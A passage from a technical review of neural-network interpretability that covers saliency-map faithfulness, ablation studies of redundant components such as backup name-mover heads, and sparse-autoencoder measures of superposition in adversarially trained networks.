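Resistance to misleading cues is a different kind of robustness, but it does not guarantee faithful maps either. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) examines networks trained with guidance about which parts of an image to use. The guidance is meant to make them rely less on shortcuts, which are cues that happen to accompany the label in the training data. One type of guidance made the networks more robust when the shortcut changed but made their explanations less faithful.

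### Stable explanations and their cost

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, argue that a more robust explanation may be less faithful, whatever the model, and they prove this for SmoothGrad. An explanation is robust if a small change to the input hardly changes it. They prove that this depends on the robustness of the model, so a robust model already has robust explanations. For other models, they prove that smoothing the model makes its explanations more robust.

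A SmoothGrad map, the average gradient over noisy copies of an image, describes a smoothed version of the network rather than the network that someone wants to explain. Suppose the network computes

$$f(x)=x+0.1\sin(100x),\qquad f'(x)=1+10\cos(100x)$$

The function's slope swings between −9 and 11 over tiny distances. Averaging over noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 removes the wave almost entirely, so SmoothGrad gives a slope of 1 everywhere. This explanation is stable, easy to read and correct about the broad trend, but it doesn't show the steep slopes that make the function easy to attack.

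*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, 2025) similarly describes SmoothGrad as explaining a simpler surrogate that lacks the fine detail a ReLU network relies on. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye, 2024) finds the same conflict for another kind of stability. More smoothing makes maps depend less on which images were used to train the network, but also makes them less faithful to the particular network being explained.

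Robust networks do not necessarily have less faithful explanations. Adversarial training changes the function itself, so in the example it would flatten the wave and leave a plain gradient close to 1, which would be both stable and faithful. Removing the wave could reduce accuracy if the wave helped with the task.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) takes a more favourable view of stability, arguing that robust interpretations should help researchers find faithful ones. Stability is a reasonable test for ruling out bad explanations, since a map that changes completely while the network behaves the same is hard to trust. But it cannot show that an explanation is faithful, because a map that marks the same pixels in every image is perfectly stable without explaining anything.

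Adversarial training can improve one measure of stability and worsen another. Bhusal and colleagues found that it made maps change less when noise was added to the image. But a second measure, the relative change in the map divided by the change in the network's class scores, got worse on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10 with the plain gradient, for example, it rose from 2.33 to 2.55. The researchers interpret this as a tradeoff in which maps may fluctuate even though the output barely changes. Part of the increase may come from the measure itself, because adversarial training makes the class scores change less, and dividing by a smaller change gives a larger number even if the map is as stable as before.

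### Which maps people prefer

Bhusal and colleagues also showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. The maps came from a standard network, a robust one, and a robust one with an added layer that blurs its internal activations. Each student saw 60 maps without knowing which network each came from. They rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

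| | Standard | Robust | Robust with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |

Robust training clearly improved the ratings, but only from disagreement to about neutral. Students often described the standard maps as too noisy and the robust maps as sharper but incomplete.

The trust ratings are a reason for caution because the students had more trust in the less accurate network. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the standard network was right 90.9 percent of the time and the robust one 80.5 percent, so the robust network made about twice as many mistakes. The accuracy gap was similar on Fashion-MNIST. The students did not have to tell right predictions from wrong ones, so the study cannot show whether the maps would have helped them do so.

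### Whether people can predict the network

A harder test is whether people can use an explanation to predict what part of a network will do. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran such a test on nine image classifiers: a standard ResNet-50, a robust ResNet-50, GoogLeNet (a 2014 design), and six larger or more recent networks. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit (here, one output channel of a layer) and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new photographs activated it more, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The example images were either photographs or synthetic images made by adjusting pixels to raise or lower the unit's activation.

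The study collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people recruited online, and about 76,000 of these responses passed the quality checks. At least 63 participants per network completed the trials, and 30 of them judged each unit.

With photographs as examples, people were right about 80 percent of the time for every network, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. With synthetic pictures, people did substantially better on the robust ResNet-50 than on the standard one, and significantly better than on every other network except GoogLeNet. This agrees with Engstrom and colleagues' earlier finding that robust networks produce recognizable pictures without extra rules. But even for the robust network, photographs were far more helpful than synthetic pictures.

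Robustness most likely improves the synthetic pictures more than it clarifies the units themselves. If the units of robust networks had much clearer meanings, people should also have done better with photographs. The test was also easy, because the two new photographs were the ones in the whole dataset that activated the unit most and least. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme photographs for the standard ResNet-50 and one other network, accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic pictures it was close to chance. They did not run this harder test on the robust network.

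Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly seven thousand units this way would cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* proposes an automated measure that could make a full comparison of robust and standard networks affordable, if it agrees with human judgment on both kinds of network.

### Images that a network treats as equivalent

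Model metamers test whether people and networks ignore the same differences between images. A metamer is a synthetic image that produces nearly the same activations in a chosen layer as a natural image. If a network ignores only what people ignore, people should recognize its metamers. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) asked participants to classify metamers. Those from the late layers of standard networks were often completely unrecognizable. Metamers from adversarially trained networks were easier to recognize, but still harder than natural images.

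Adversarial robustness did not fully explain how recognizable a network's metamers were, since changes to a network could improve one without improving the other as much. When people had trouble recognizing a network's metamers, other networks tended to as well, which suggests that each network ignores some differences for reasons specific to that network. This evidence is stronger than pictures judged by eye, and it covers internal layers as well as gradients. However, people can recognize a metamer without knowing how the network uses the activations that the metamer shares with the original.

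### Whether people decide better

User studies that compare explanations of robust and standard networks seem to be rare, even in 2025 and 2026. Bhusal and colleagues measured people's opinions, while the other experiments measured predictions about single units and recognition of synthetic images. None of them tested whether seeing a robust network's explanation makes someone better at deciding when to accept the network's answer.

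Such an experiment would have to account for the difference in accuracy. On 100 ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the robust network of Bhusal and colleagues makes about 19.5 mistakes and the standard one about 9.1. For the robust network to be the better assistant, people would have to correct more than half of its mistakes without rejecting any right answers, even if they caught none of the standard network's mistakes. Milder adversarial training would make the comparison fairer. Aggarwal and colleagues obtained readable gradients from a CIFAR-10 network that was as accurate as the standard one. With such a network, any difference in people's decisions would be easier to attribute to the explanations.

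## What ablation experiments show about redundancy

Networks can tolerate the loss of components as well as resist adversarial inputs, and this tolerance makes single ablations less informative. Language models do compensate for missing components, though usually only partly. Researchers can still find the redundant components, but they need more measurements and often some prior knowledge of the network.

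### Why removing one component at a time can fail

Ablating one component at a time can be misleading even when only two components are redundant. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which an input X is either 0 or 1, components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. When X is 1, setting either component to 0 leaves the output at 1 because the other is still 1. Single ablation therefore gives both components a score of zero, even though the output depends entirely on them.

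Measuring faithfulness does not identify the correct circuit, because a circuit with only A, one with only B and one with both all produce the right output for every input. Preferring the smallest faithful circuit is worse, because it rules out the correct one, which has both components. Switching a component on instead of off does help. When X is 0, setting either A or B to 1 changes the output to 1, and only the circuit with both components reproduces both effects.

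*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) applies this idea to automated searches for circuits. The usual search replaces a component's activation with one from a corrupted input and checks whether the output gets worse. This can miss components joined by an OR, as A and B are. The reverse test starts from the corrupted input and restores one normal activation at a time. It finds both components of an OR, since restoring either is enough to restore the output. But it misses components joined by an AND, because restoring one has no effect while the other is still corrupted. Searches that combined the two tests produced more complete circuits than the usual test alone, and their results varied less from run to run.

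*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of redundancy with a standard example from philosophy, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. In overdetermination, both rocks hit the bottle at once, and either alone would have broken it. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if hers had not. Similarly, a network has overdetermination if two active components each suffice for the output, and preemption if a backup acts only when the primary component fails.

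Either kind of redundancy can hide a component's role from a test of whether the output changes without that component. In preemption, simple ablation finds the primary component if the backup compensates only partly. Mueller writes that ablation misses only the backup, but if the backup compensates fully, removing the primary component doesn't change the output either. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) makes this point about preemption in general.

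With preemption, a researcher can detect the primary component's effect by holding the backup at its value from the normal run. Removing the primary component then changes the output. This doesn't work with overdetermination, because the component held at its normal value is enough to produce the output by itself, so the researcher has to remove both.

Removing components one at a time can also understate their importance when they aren't duplicates. Suppose two neurons each add 3 to the input of a third, whose activation follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve from 0 to 1. The third neuron's activation is 0.998 with both, 0.953 with one and 0.5 with neither. Removing either neuron alone lowers it by 0.045, so the two separate effects add up to 0.09. Removing both together lowers it by 0.498, more than five times as much.

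In 2024 Mueller noted that nobody had yet demonstrated overdetermination in a large language model. In these models, most components that contribute to the same output seem to make separate, measurable contributions. Some evidence of hidden joint effects comes from networks that perform simpler tasks. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) studied transformers (the type of network behind language models) that reverse or sort sequences. Gradients ranked some early components highly, although removing them individually did almost no harm. Removing them together did 14 times the damage that the individual results predicted. Ye treats the high gradient scores as errors, but the joint result suggests that these components mattered as a group.

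### The name movers and their backups

The best-studied backups belong to the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), the task on which Elimadi measured faithfulness. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 Small continues sentences such as "When Anna and Tom arrived, Tom gave the keys to". They measured performance by the margin between the logits of the right and wrong names. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next word before converting the scores into probabilities. The average margin was 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3 percent of the time.

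Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "Tom" has occurred twice. Others pass this information to three heads called name movers, which then copy "Anna" rather than "Tom" to the output. Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the score of the name that the name movers promote. Wang and colleagues speculate that lowering this score protects the model from large losses when its prediction is wrong.

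Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names, which removes the information about who received the keys. The margin fell by only 5 percent. Other heads had started to copy the right name, and they labelled the eight with the largest direct influence as backup name movers. Four of the eight already behaved much like name movers before the removal. The rest were more varied, including two that copied both names equally.

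Faithfulness gave no hint that the backups existed. A simpler circuit without the backups and the negative name movers came within 0.1 of the full model's margin, closer than the 26-head circuit, which fell short by 0.46. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness, which asks whether the circuit C and the full model M still behave alike after losing the same components K:

$$\text{incompleteness}(K)=\left|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\right|$$

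F is the average margin. If K contains the three name movers, the simpler circuit fails but the model does not, so the difference is large. In this case, a circuit can be faithful to the model's normal behaviour without any backups, but it needs them to predict what happens after damage. Even the 26-head circuit was not complete in the worst case. A search for the sets K with the largest incompleteness found values of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the original margin.

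### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout had caused the backups, since it trains a network to work with missing parts. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout.

They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the logit of the predicted word would fall if the layer's own contribution disappeared and all other components kept their normal outputs. The total effect is how much the logit actually falls when the researcher ablates the layer and lets later layers respond. The difference is the compensation:

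$$\text{compensation}=\text{direct effect}-\text{total effect}$$

On 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport an athlete plays, McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers. One would expect it to be at least as large, because later layers may depend on the ablated one. But when the researchers ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its contribution. Some late MLP layers, which consist of ordinary neurons and normally lower the logit of the predicted word, also lowered it less after the ablation.

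These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Ablating a middle layer that contributes 2 to the logit, for example, lowers the output by only about 0.6. The size of the direct effect also predicted the size of the compensation, explaining 92 percent of the variance for layer 23 of 32. Because the compensation was incomplete, ablation still gave some indication of which layers mattered, but it underestimated their contribution.

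### How much repair there is, and where it comes from

McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers on one type of prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) per model. They found self-repair in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models of various sizes, mainly for heads in later layers, but it was much less regular than the results for whole layers suggested. For the same head, later components might compensate for nearly all of the loss on one token and very little on the next. Sometimes they overcorrected, so that the model's prediction improved after the ablation.

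Part of this repair happens without any backup. Every component in a transformer adds its output to a running total, and a step called LayerNorm divides the total by its size before the model computes the logits. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and amplifies the rest. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 10, and removing it makes the remaining contributions 2 percent larger. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They consider this figure only a rough indication because the fraction varies so much.

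They attribute another part to anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit of the right word, and a later neuron responds to that signal by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons can account for much of this effect. When one head was removed from Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the layer, made up for at least 10 percent of the head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. But different neurons were involved on different prompts. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16 percent of the tokens.

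Self-repair is therefore not always a sign of redundancy. Neither LayerNorm nor a neuron that stops erasing contains a second copy of the missing information. Researchers can eliminate LayerNorm's contribution by fixing its scaling factor at the normal value during the ablation. Rushing and Nanda consider imperfect repair a moderate problem for finding circuits. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out even if ablation underestimates their effects by half. Components of borderline importance are easier to misjudge, especially if some are repaired more than others.

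### Emergency backups or permanent counterweights

An ablation compares only two states, with and without the component. It cannot show whether another component switches on in an emergency or always responds in proportion to the signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, separated these possibilities by changing the signal gradually. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and in each model they found one or two neurons that accounted for slightly more than half of the model's preference for the right answer. They then set these neurons to various strengths λ, where 1 is the normal value, 0 is neutral and −1 is the value for the opposite answer. For each component r further along in the network, they measured its contribution to the right answer and fitted a straight line:

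$$E_r(\lambda)=a_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

Most of the contributions changed steadily as the signal weakened, whereas an emergency backup would contribute little until the signal had nearly disappeared and then rise sharply. Lines fitted at three signal strengths explained 65 to 91 percent of the variance at two others, depending on the model. Of 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 components counterweights. They counteract the signal when it is present, so they appear to compensate when it is weakened. The share of counterweights in a whole network may be different, because the researchers selected components related to words for truth and falsity.

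On the name task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. On the true-or-false task, LayerNorm accounted for at most 4.5 percent of the repair that the researchers checked, much less than the 30 percent estimated from ordinary text. This may be because removing a head shrinks the running total, while swapping a signal for its opposite doesn't necessarily do so.

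If many apparent backups are permanent counterweights, researchers may be able to find them without removing anything. Ahmad and colleagues used only the network's weights to compare the direction in which the main neurons write their signal with the directions that later components read. This comparison predicted fairly well which components would respond most strongly (rank correlation of 0.73).

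Larger models may also compensate less for removed components. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied the name task in six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They removed enough of the heads that retrieve the right name to take away 0.5 of the margin directly. The other components restored about 0.55 in the smallest model, slightly more than the loss, but only about 0.12 in the largest.

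One reason is that the smallest model has more suppression to release. Its suppressing heads, which resemble the negative name movers, lowered the normal margin by about 1.1, compared with 0.2 in the largest model. Backups contributed less overall in the larger models, but they still contributed. In the largest model, a removal with a direct effect of 0.85 lowered the margin by 0.58. When Gupta and colleagues held selected backups at their normal outputs, the same removal lowered it by 0.88.

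Ablation may therefore underestimate the importance of the heads for this task less in large models, where removing them also does more damage. But finding the backup heads may take more work in these models. A single head provided at least 90 percent of the helpful response in the model with 1 billion parameters, while it took 34 heads to reach that share in the model with 12 billion. These results come from one task and mainly one family of models, so they do not establish a general trend.

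### Finding the backups

The influence of one component can depend on the state of the others, so scoring each component separately can mislead. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard method of replacing one activation at a time measures a mixture of the component's own effect and its interactions with other components. In the GPT-2 name circuit, this method either missed components that matter only in certain states of the network or overstated their importance.

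Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turn this dependence into a method for finding backups. A researcher first chooses a set S of primary components, such as the three name movers. For every other component u, the researcher measures the effect of removing u twice, once with S in place and once with S already removed. The score is the increase:

$$\text{score}(u)=\mathcal{E}(u\mid S\text{ removed})-\mathcal{E}(u\mid S\text{ present})$$

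Here 𝓔 is the average squared change in the model's logits, with more weight on likely words. A component that is equally important in both conditions scores zero, while a backup scores highly because it matters more once the primary components are removed.

Gong and colleagues prove that some such comparison is necessary if a backup is completely dormant. In the intact model, a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same gradient and an ablation effect of zero, so no score based only on these quantities can tell them apart. Other methods, such as reading the weights or trying different inputs, might still reveal the backup. Rushing and Nanda note, for example, that the backup name movers sometimes copy names in ordinary text even in the intact model.

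On the prompts that Gong and colleagues used, removing the three name movers lowered the margin by only 0.28 from its normal value of 2.57. Removing the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. The backups already contributed 0.57 directly to the margin before the name movers were removed, and this rose to 1.68 afterwards.

The new score identified these eight backups among the 141 remaining heads much better than methods that use only the intact model. Given a random backup and a random other head, it ranked the backup higher with a probability of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best of those methods and 0.5 for guessing. Most of the improvement comes from comparing the intact model with the damaged one, since a gradient-based method reached 0.938 when Gong and colleagues applied it to both. As a control, they removed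 other sets of three heads at similar depths that did similar damage. The probability then fell to about 0.40, so the score depends on which heads are missing, not only on how badly the model is damaged.

This test somewhat favours the method, because Wang and colleagues originally identified the backups by their influence after removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues also tested more independently whether the selected heads do the repairing. After removing the name movers, they held the eight highest-scoring heads at their normal outputs so that these heads could not respond. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they held eight random heads. Adding the eight highest-scoring heads to a circuit without backups also reduced its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding random heads left it at about 0.50.

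The evidence from other circuits is weaker. In 11 of 12 tests on four types of head in GPT-2 Small, the score correlated positively with how much repair each head provided, but the correlation averaged only 0.12 across all 12. In eight other language models, heads selected using the score completed a circuit better than random heads did. They also gave a larger improvement than other heads with the same role, a stricter control, in five of the eight models.

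The method's main limitation is that the researcher has to supply the primary set, which also has to be large enough. If three components are each sufficient for an output, removing one and then testing another changes nothing, because the third remains. The researcher has to remove two before ablating the third has an effect. If the researcher doesn't know any member of a redundant group, single ablations don't show where to start.

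### When different groups of neurons change the same answer

Even a group of components that clearly changes the output may not be the only one that can. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested this with two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. To answer "Scar", a model first has to identify the main character as Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 influential neurons and gave them the activations they have when the model is asked only for the intermediate answer, here "Simba". In 28 of 32 cases across three small language models, the model then preferred the intermediate answer.

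Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. In 17 of the 28 cases (61 percent), two subsets with no neurons in common each changed the answer. This happened in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. The smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons, depending on the case. A claim that a particular group of 12 neurons is responsible for an answer can therefore include neurons that aren't needed and overlook other groups that would also change the answer.

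The two groups of neurons here differ from backups because interfering with either one changes the output, whereas removing one of two redundant components leaves it unchanged. Much of the result may follow from simple addition, because the effect of a subset was roughly proportional to the sum of its neurons' separate effects. Suppose interfering with each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin (the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's) by 1. If the margin starts at 3, interfering with any four neurons makes it negative, and there are many ways to choose two separate groups of four. If it starts at 7, making it negative takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight must overlap.

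The data fit this explanation. Disjoint subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the comparison is exploratory. The subsets also came only from neurons selected for their individual influence, so it is unknown whether groups of other neurons would work. In cases like these, reporting each neuron's contribution and the margin is more informative than naming one responsible group.

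Ablation can exaggerate what a component contributes to a particular answer as well as hide it. In Qwen3-0.6B, Yavuz found that setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the margin on questions about capital cities by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions hardly changed the margin. These activations were nearly the same for every question, so the model depended on the neurons, but they didn't help it tell Paris from Stockholm.

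Whole circuits can differ in the same way. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) presents two circuits for the name task that both have perfect accuracy but share only 4.1 percent of their combined parts. Accuracy is a lenient criterion, though, because it ignores how strongly a circuit favors the correct name.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, suggest that such differences need not reflect different computations. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that involves copying an earlier token in a sequence, varying how common the tokens were. The circuits differed in their connections, but connections found only with rare tokens, for example, also helped with common ones. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits were enough to recover at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Repeating a search and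 keeping the connections found in most runs can therefore separate the stable part of a circuit from connections that the search method included arbitrarily.

### The cost of accounting for redundancy

Redundancy mainly affects the number of measurements needed for an explanation. Testing the 141 heads outside the name-mover set one at a time takes 141 ablations, and testing each with and without the name movers takes about twice as many. Testing every pair of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads would take 10,296 ablations, and testing every subset of the 26-head circuit would take about 67 million. Wang and colleagues therefore had to sample subsets, and some of the gaps they found remain unexplained.

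A researcher who relies on single ablations can thus miss important components or identify a circuit that fails to predict the effects of damage. But the compensation in these experiments was usually partial, and removing several components together exposed much of what single ablations had hidden. When a circuit is known, its tolerance to component loss means that attribution takes more work but is still possible. Attribution is harder when no member of a redundant group is known, because the number of combinations to test grows quickly with the size of the group.

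## Features and circuits compared in matched networks

Researchers have compared the features and circuits of adversarially trained networks with those of standard ones. Sparse autoencoders reconstruct the activations of robust networks more accurately, which suggests that these activations are simpler. But adversarial training sometimes adds features. A researcher has compared circuit sizes in only one language model. The robust version's circuit was clearly smaller only when it had to reproduce at least 90 percent of the behaviour.

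### Reconstructing the activations of robust networks

Gorton and Lewis used four ResNet18 image classifiers that another group had trained on ImageNet, one in the standard way and three against ℓ2 attacks of size 1, 3 and 5. They trained SAEs on each network's activations at four depths. In the SAEs for the main comparison, only the k strongest entries could be active at once, with k set to 8, 16 or 32. They standardised each network's activations first so that smaller activations would not lead to a smaller reconstruction error. At a given k, the error was consistently lower for the more robust networks.

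Gorton and Lewis treat this error as an indirect measure of superposition. A network with more superposition has more features for the SAE to learn, and more of them are active on any one image. When the directions are crowded, the SAE also has to either represent one strong feature as several others or leave out weak ones. Gorton and Lewis could think of no change in a network besides less superposition that would lower the error. They add that predicting a surprising result counts in favor of their hypothesis.

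Shi and colleagues object that other explanations for SAE error remain untested, which limits what we can infer from the error about the number of features or their overlap. Their survey describes several sources of error that do not require superposition. SAEs recover rare features less well than common ones, and some dictionary entries never become active. Part of an activation may be dense, so no sum of a few entries can capture it. A feature that follows a curve rather than a straight line may need many entries. Adversarial training could affect any of these.

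An even simpler alternative is that fewer features are active on each image. Suppose each image activates 20 equally strong features in orthogonal directions, so there is no superposition. An SAE that finds these directions but can use only 8 entries misses 12 features and leaves 60 percent of the activation's squared length unexplained. If adversarial training reduces the number of active features to 10, the SAE misses only 2, or 20 percent. The error falls by two thirds even though there was no superposition to reduce. Something similar could easily happen in a network that has become less accurate and responds to less of the image, and Gorton and Lewis did not match the networks on accuracy.

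Their other experiment with SAEs compares ordinary images with attacked ones. If attacks work through interference, they should disturb many features at once. At the deepest of the four stages, an ordinary image activated 126 SAE entries on average, an image altered by a one-step attack 128, and an image altered by projected gradient descent 351. The large increase under the stronger attack fits the interference argument, but the SAEs were trained on ordinary images and might need extra entries for any unfamiliar pattern of activations. Comparing the attacked images with images disturbed equally strongly by random noise would help separate these explanations.

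### Effective features

A different way to use SAEs is to estimate how many features a layer represents. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* does this by calculating how evenly the SAE's activity is spread over its entries. Let pᵢ be entry i's share of the total activation, added up over many inputs. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

$$F=e^{H(p)},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

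Suppose a layer has two neurons, and four SAE entries account for all its activity. If each accounts for 25 percent, then H = ln 4 and F = 4. If one accounts for 70 percent and the others for 10 percent each, then H is 0.94 and F is 2.6. The measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons, which is 2 in the first case and 1.3 in the second. A value above 1 means the layer would need more neurons to carry the same features without interference.

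The researchers checked the measure on 100 toy models that each represented 20 features with 5 neurons. The values obtained through SAEs correlated at 0.94 with those calculated directly from the models' weights. In a test on a simple task, F levelled off as the researchers enlarged the SAE's dictionary, provided the penalty on activity was strong enough. With a weak penalty, F kept growing because the SAE split single features into ever smaller pieces.

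Splitting is a risk for any measure of this kind. Shi and colleagues describe an artificial dataset with only two true features, on which a dictionary of 1,000 random entries achieved a better training score than the best two-entry dictionary over a wide range of penalties. The value of F for a single network therefore means little, and comparing two networks requires SAEs with the same settings.

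The same SAE settings may affect two networks differently. If all of a layer's activations shrink by half, the squared reconstruction error falls to a quarter but the penalty on activity falls only to a half, so the penalty becomes twice as strong relative to the error. Adversarial training could therefore change F by changing the scale of the activations, without changing the features. Gorton and Lewis avoided this problem by standardising the activations, but the SAE settings listed in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* don't include that step.

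### When adversarial training adds features

The researchers trained fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing, and ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. They varied the difficulty of the task by using 2, 3, 5 or all 10 of a dataset's classes, and varied capacity by changing the number of neurons or filters in each layer. They fitted a straight line to F as a function of the attack limit ε used in training, and divided its slope by the F of the standard network to get a relative slope. A positive relative slope means adversarial training adds effective features.

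The slopes were not all negative, so adversarial training did not always reduce superposition, contrary to what Elhage and colleagues had suggested. With two classes, it increased F to as much as twice its value in the standard network, but with ten classes it reduced F by up to 60 percent, especially in early layers.

The effect shifted towards losing features on harder tasks. Each step from 2 to 3 to 5 to 10 classes lowered the relative slope by 0.745 (standard error 0.122), or about 22 percent of the standard network's effective features at ε = 0.3. Fashion-MNIST, the harder of the two simple datasets, also had lower slopes than MNIST, although the evidence for this difference is weaker (p = 0.047).

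They also tested whether networks with more capacity tend to gain features from adversarial training. Networks with a single hidden layer of 8 units lost features regardless of the number of classes, while those with 512 units gained features even with all ten. ResNet-18 showed the same trend on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training hardly changed the overall number of features at a quarter of the normal width but greatly increased it at twice that width. This test used only four widths, but the relation was strong (p = 0.004).

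The paper calls these two outcomes the abundance regime and the scarcity regime. In the abundance regime, the network has spare capacity and adds features, perhaps because some of them help it withstand attacks. In the scarcity regime, the task already takes up most of the capacity, so the network must give up features to become robust. The toy models in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* suggest how this might happen. When trained adversarially, they dropped the features that an attacker could most easily overwhelm.

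A single network can gain and lose features at different depths. In ResNet-18, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, the middle layers changed little, and the deep layers ended up with up to four times their original number. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that early layers have to drop features because tiny changes to pixels affect them most directly, while deep layers can add features because they represent more meaningful properties of the image. The overall figure for ResNet-18 mainly reflects the gains in the deep layers because the researchers weighted each layer by its number of parameters.

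The regimes describe a trend but do not reliably predict how an individual network will behave. With three classes, F often rose under weak adversarial training and fell below its original level under strong training, which a straight line cannot capture. Contrary to the trend, some fully connected networks had fewer effective features with two classes than with three. The researchers could not explain these exceptions.

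### Does a gain in features contradict the interference argument?

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* presents the gains in features as evidence against the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability. This is too strong, because a network can gain features without gaining overlap. If a layer of 512 neurons goes from 50 features to 100, all of them can still be at right angles. The paper reports its adversarial training results as ratios to the standard network, so they do not show whether the layers that gained features had more features than neurons. The interference argument predicts less harmful overlap in robust networks, which implies fewer features only when features outnumber neurons.

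The gains are evidence against the simpler explanation that robust networks look more interpretable because they contain fewer features. If that were the whole explanation, adversarial training should reduce F everywhere. Yet robust ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 have the readable gradients described earlier, and this combination of architecture and dataset had the largest gain in deep-layer features. As the paper points out, a network may instead replace cues that people cannot see with a larger number of features that they can understand. Testing this would require people, or an automated substitute, to judge the individual features of both networks.

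The ImageNet results of Gorton and Lewis fit the scarcity regime, because distinguishing 1,000 kinds of object is demanding for a ResNet18, much more so than distinguishing the ten classes of CIFAR-10. On this reading, SAEs reconstruct the activations of their robust networks better because those networks represent fewer features. But neither group applied its measure to the other's networks, so this is only a plausible interpretation.

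The two measures could move in opposite directions in the same network, because SAE error at a fixed k depends on how many features are active on one input, while F depends on how many are in use over the whole dataset. Suppose a standard network has 500 equally common features, with 20 active on each image, and the robust version has 1,000, with 10 active on each. F doubles, but if the feature directions are at right angles, the error of an SAE with k = 8 falls from 60 to 20 percent, as in the earlier example. Better reconstruction therefore doesn't imply that a person has fewer features to learn, although it may mean that fewer are needed to describe any one input.

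Neither measure counts features directly. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has yet shown that a layer of a trained network contains more recoverable features than dimensions, given an agreed list of features and a stated accuracy. It is also unknown whether overlap can be reduced at a fixed capacity in a way that improves robustness and keeps task performance the same.

### Matching two language models

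A comparison is easier to interpret if the networks differ only in their robustness. Elimadi came closer to this by continuing to train seven copies of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) on the same billion tokens of web text in the same order. One copy had ordinary training. For the other six, part of the loss came from predicting text while a ten-step attack perturbed the vectors that represent the tokens. The six differed in the size of the attack (5, 7.5 or 10 percent of the average vector length) and in the share of the loss computed under attack (20 or 50 percent).

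Elimadi had first tried to train models from scratch, but after 9.9 billion tokens the standard model picked the right name on the indirect object task only 55.4 percent of the time, so there was hardly any ability to study. A model trained against a one-step attack had a loss of 1.20 under that attack but 24.70 under a ten-step attack, so it had learned to resist only the weaker one.

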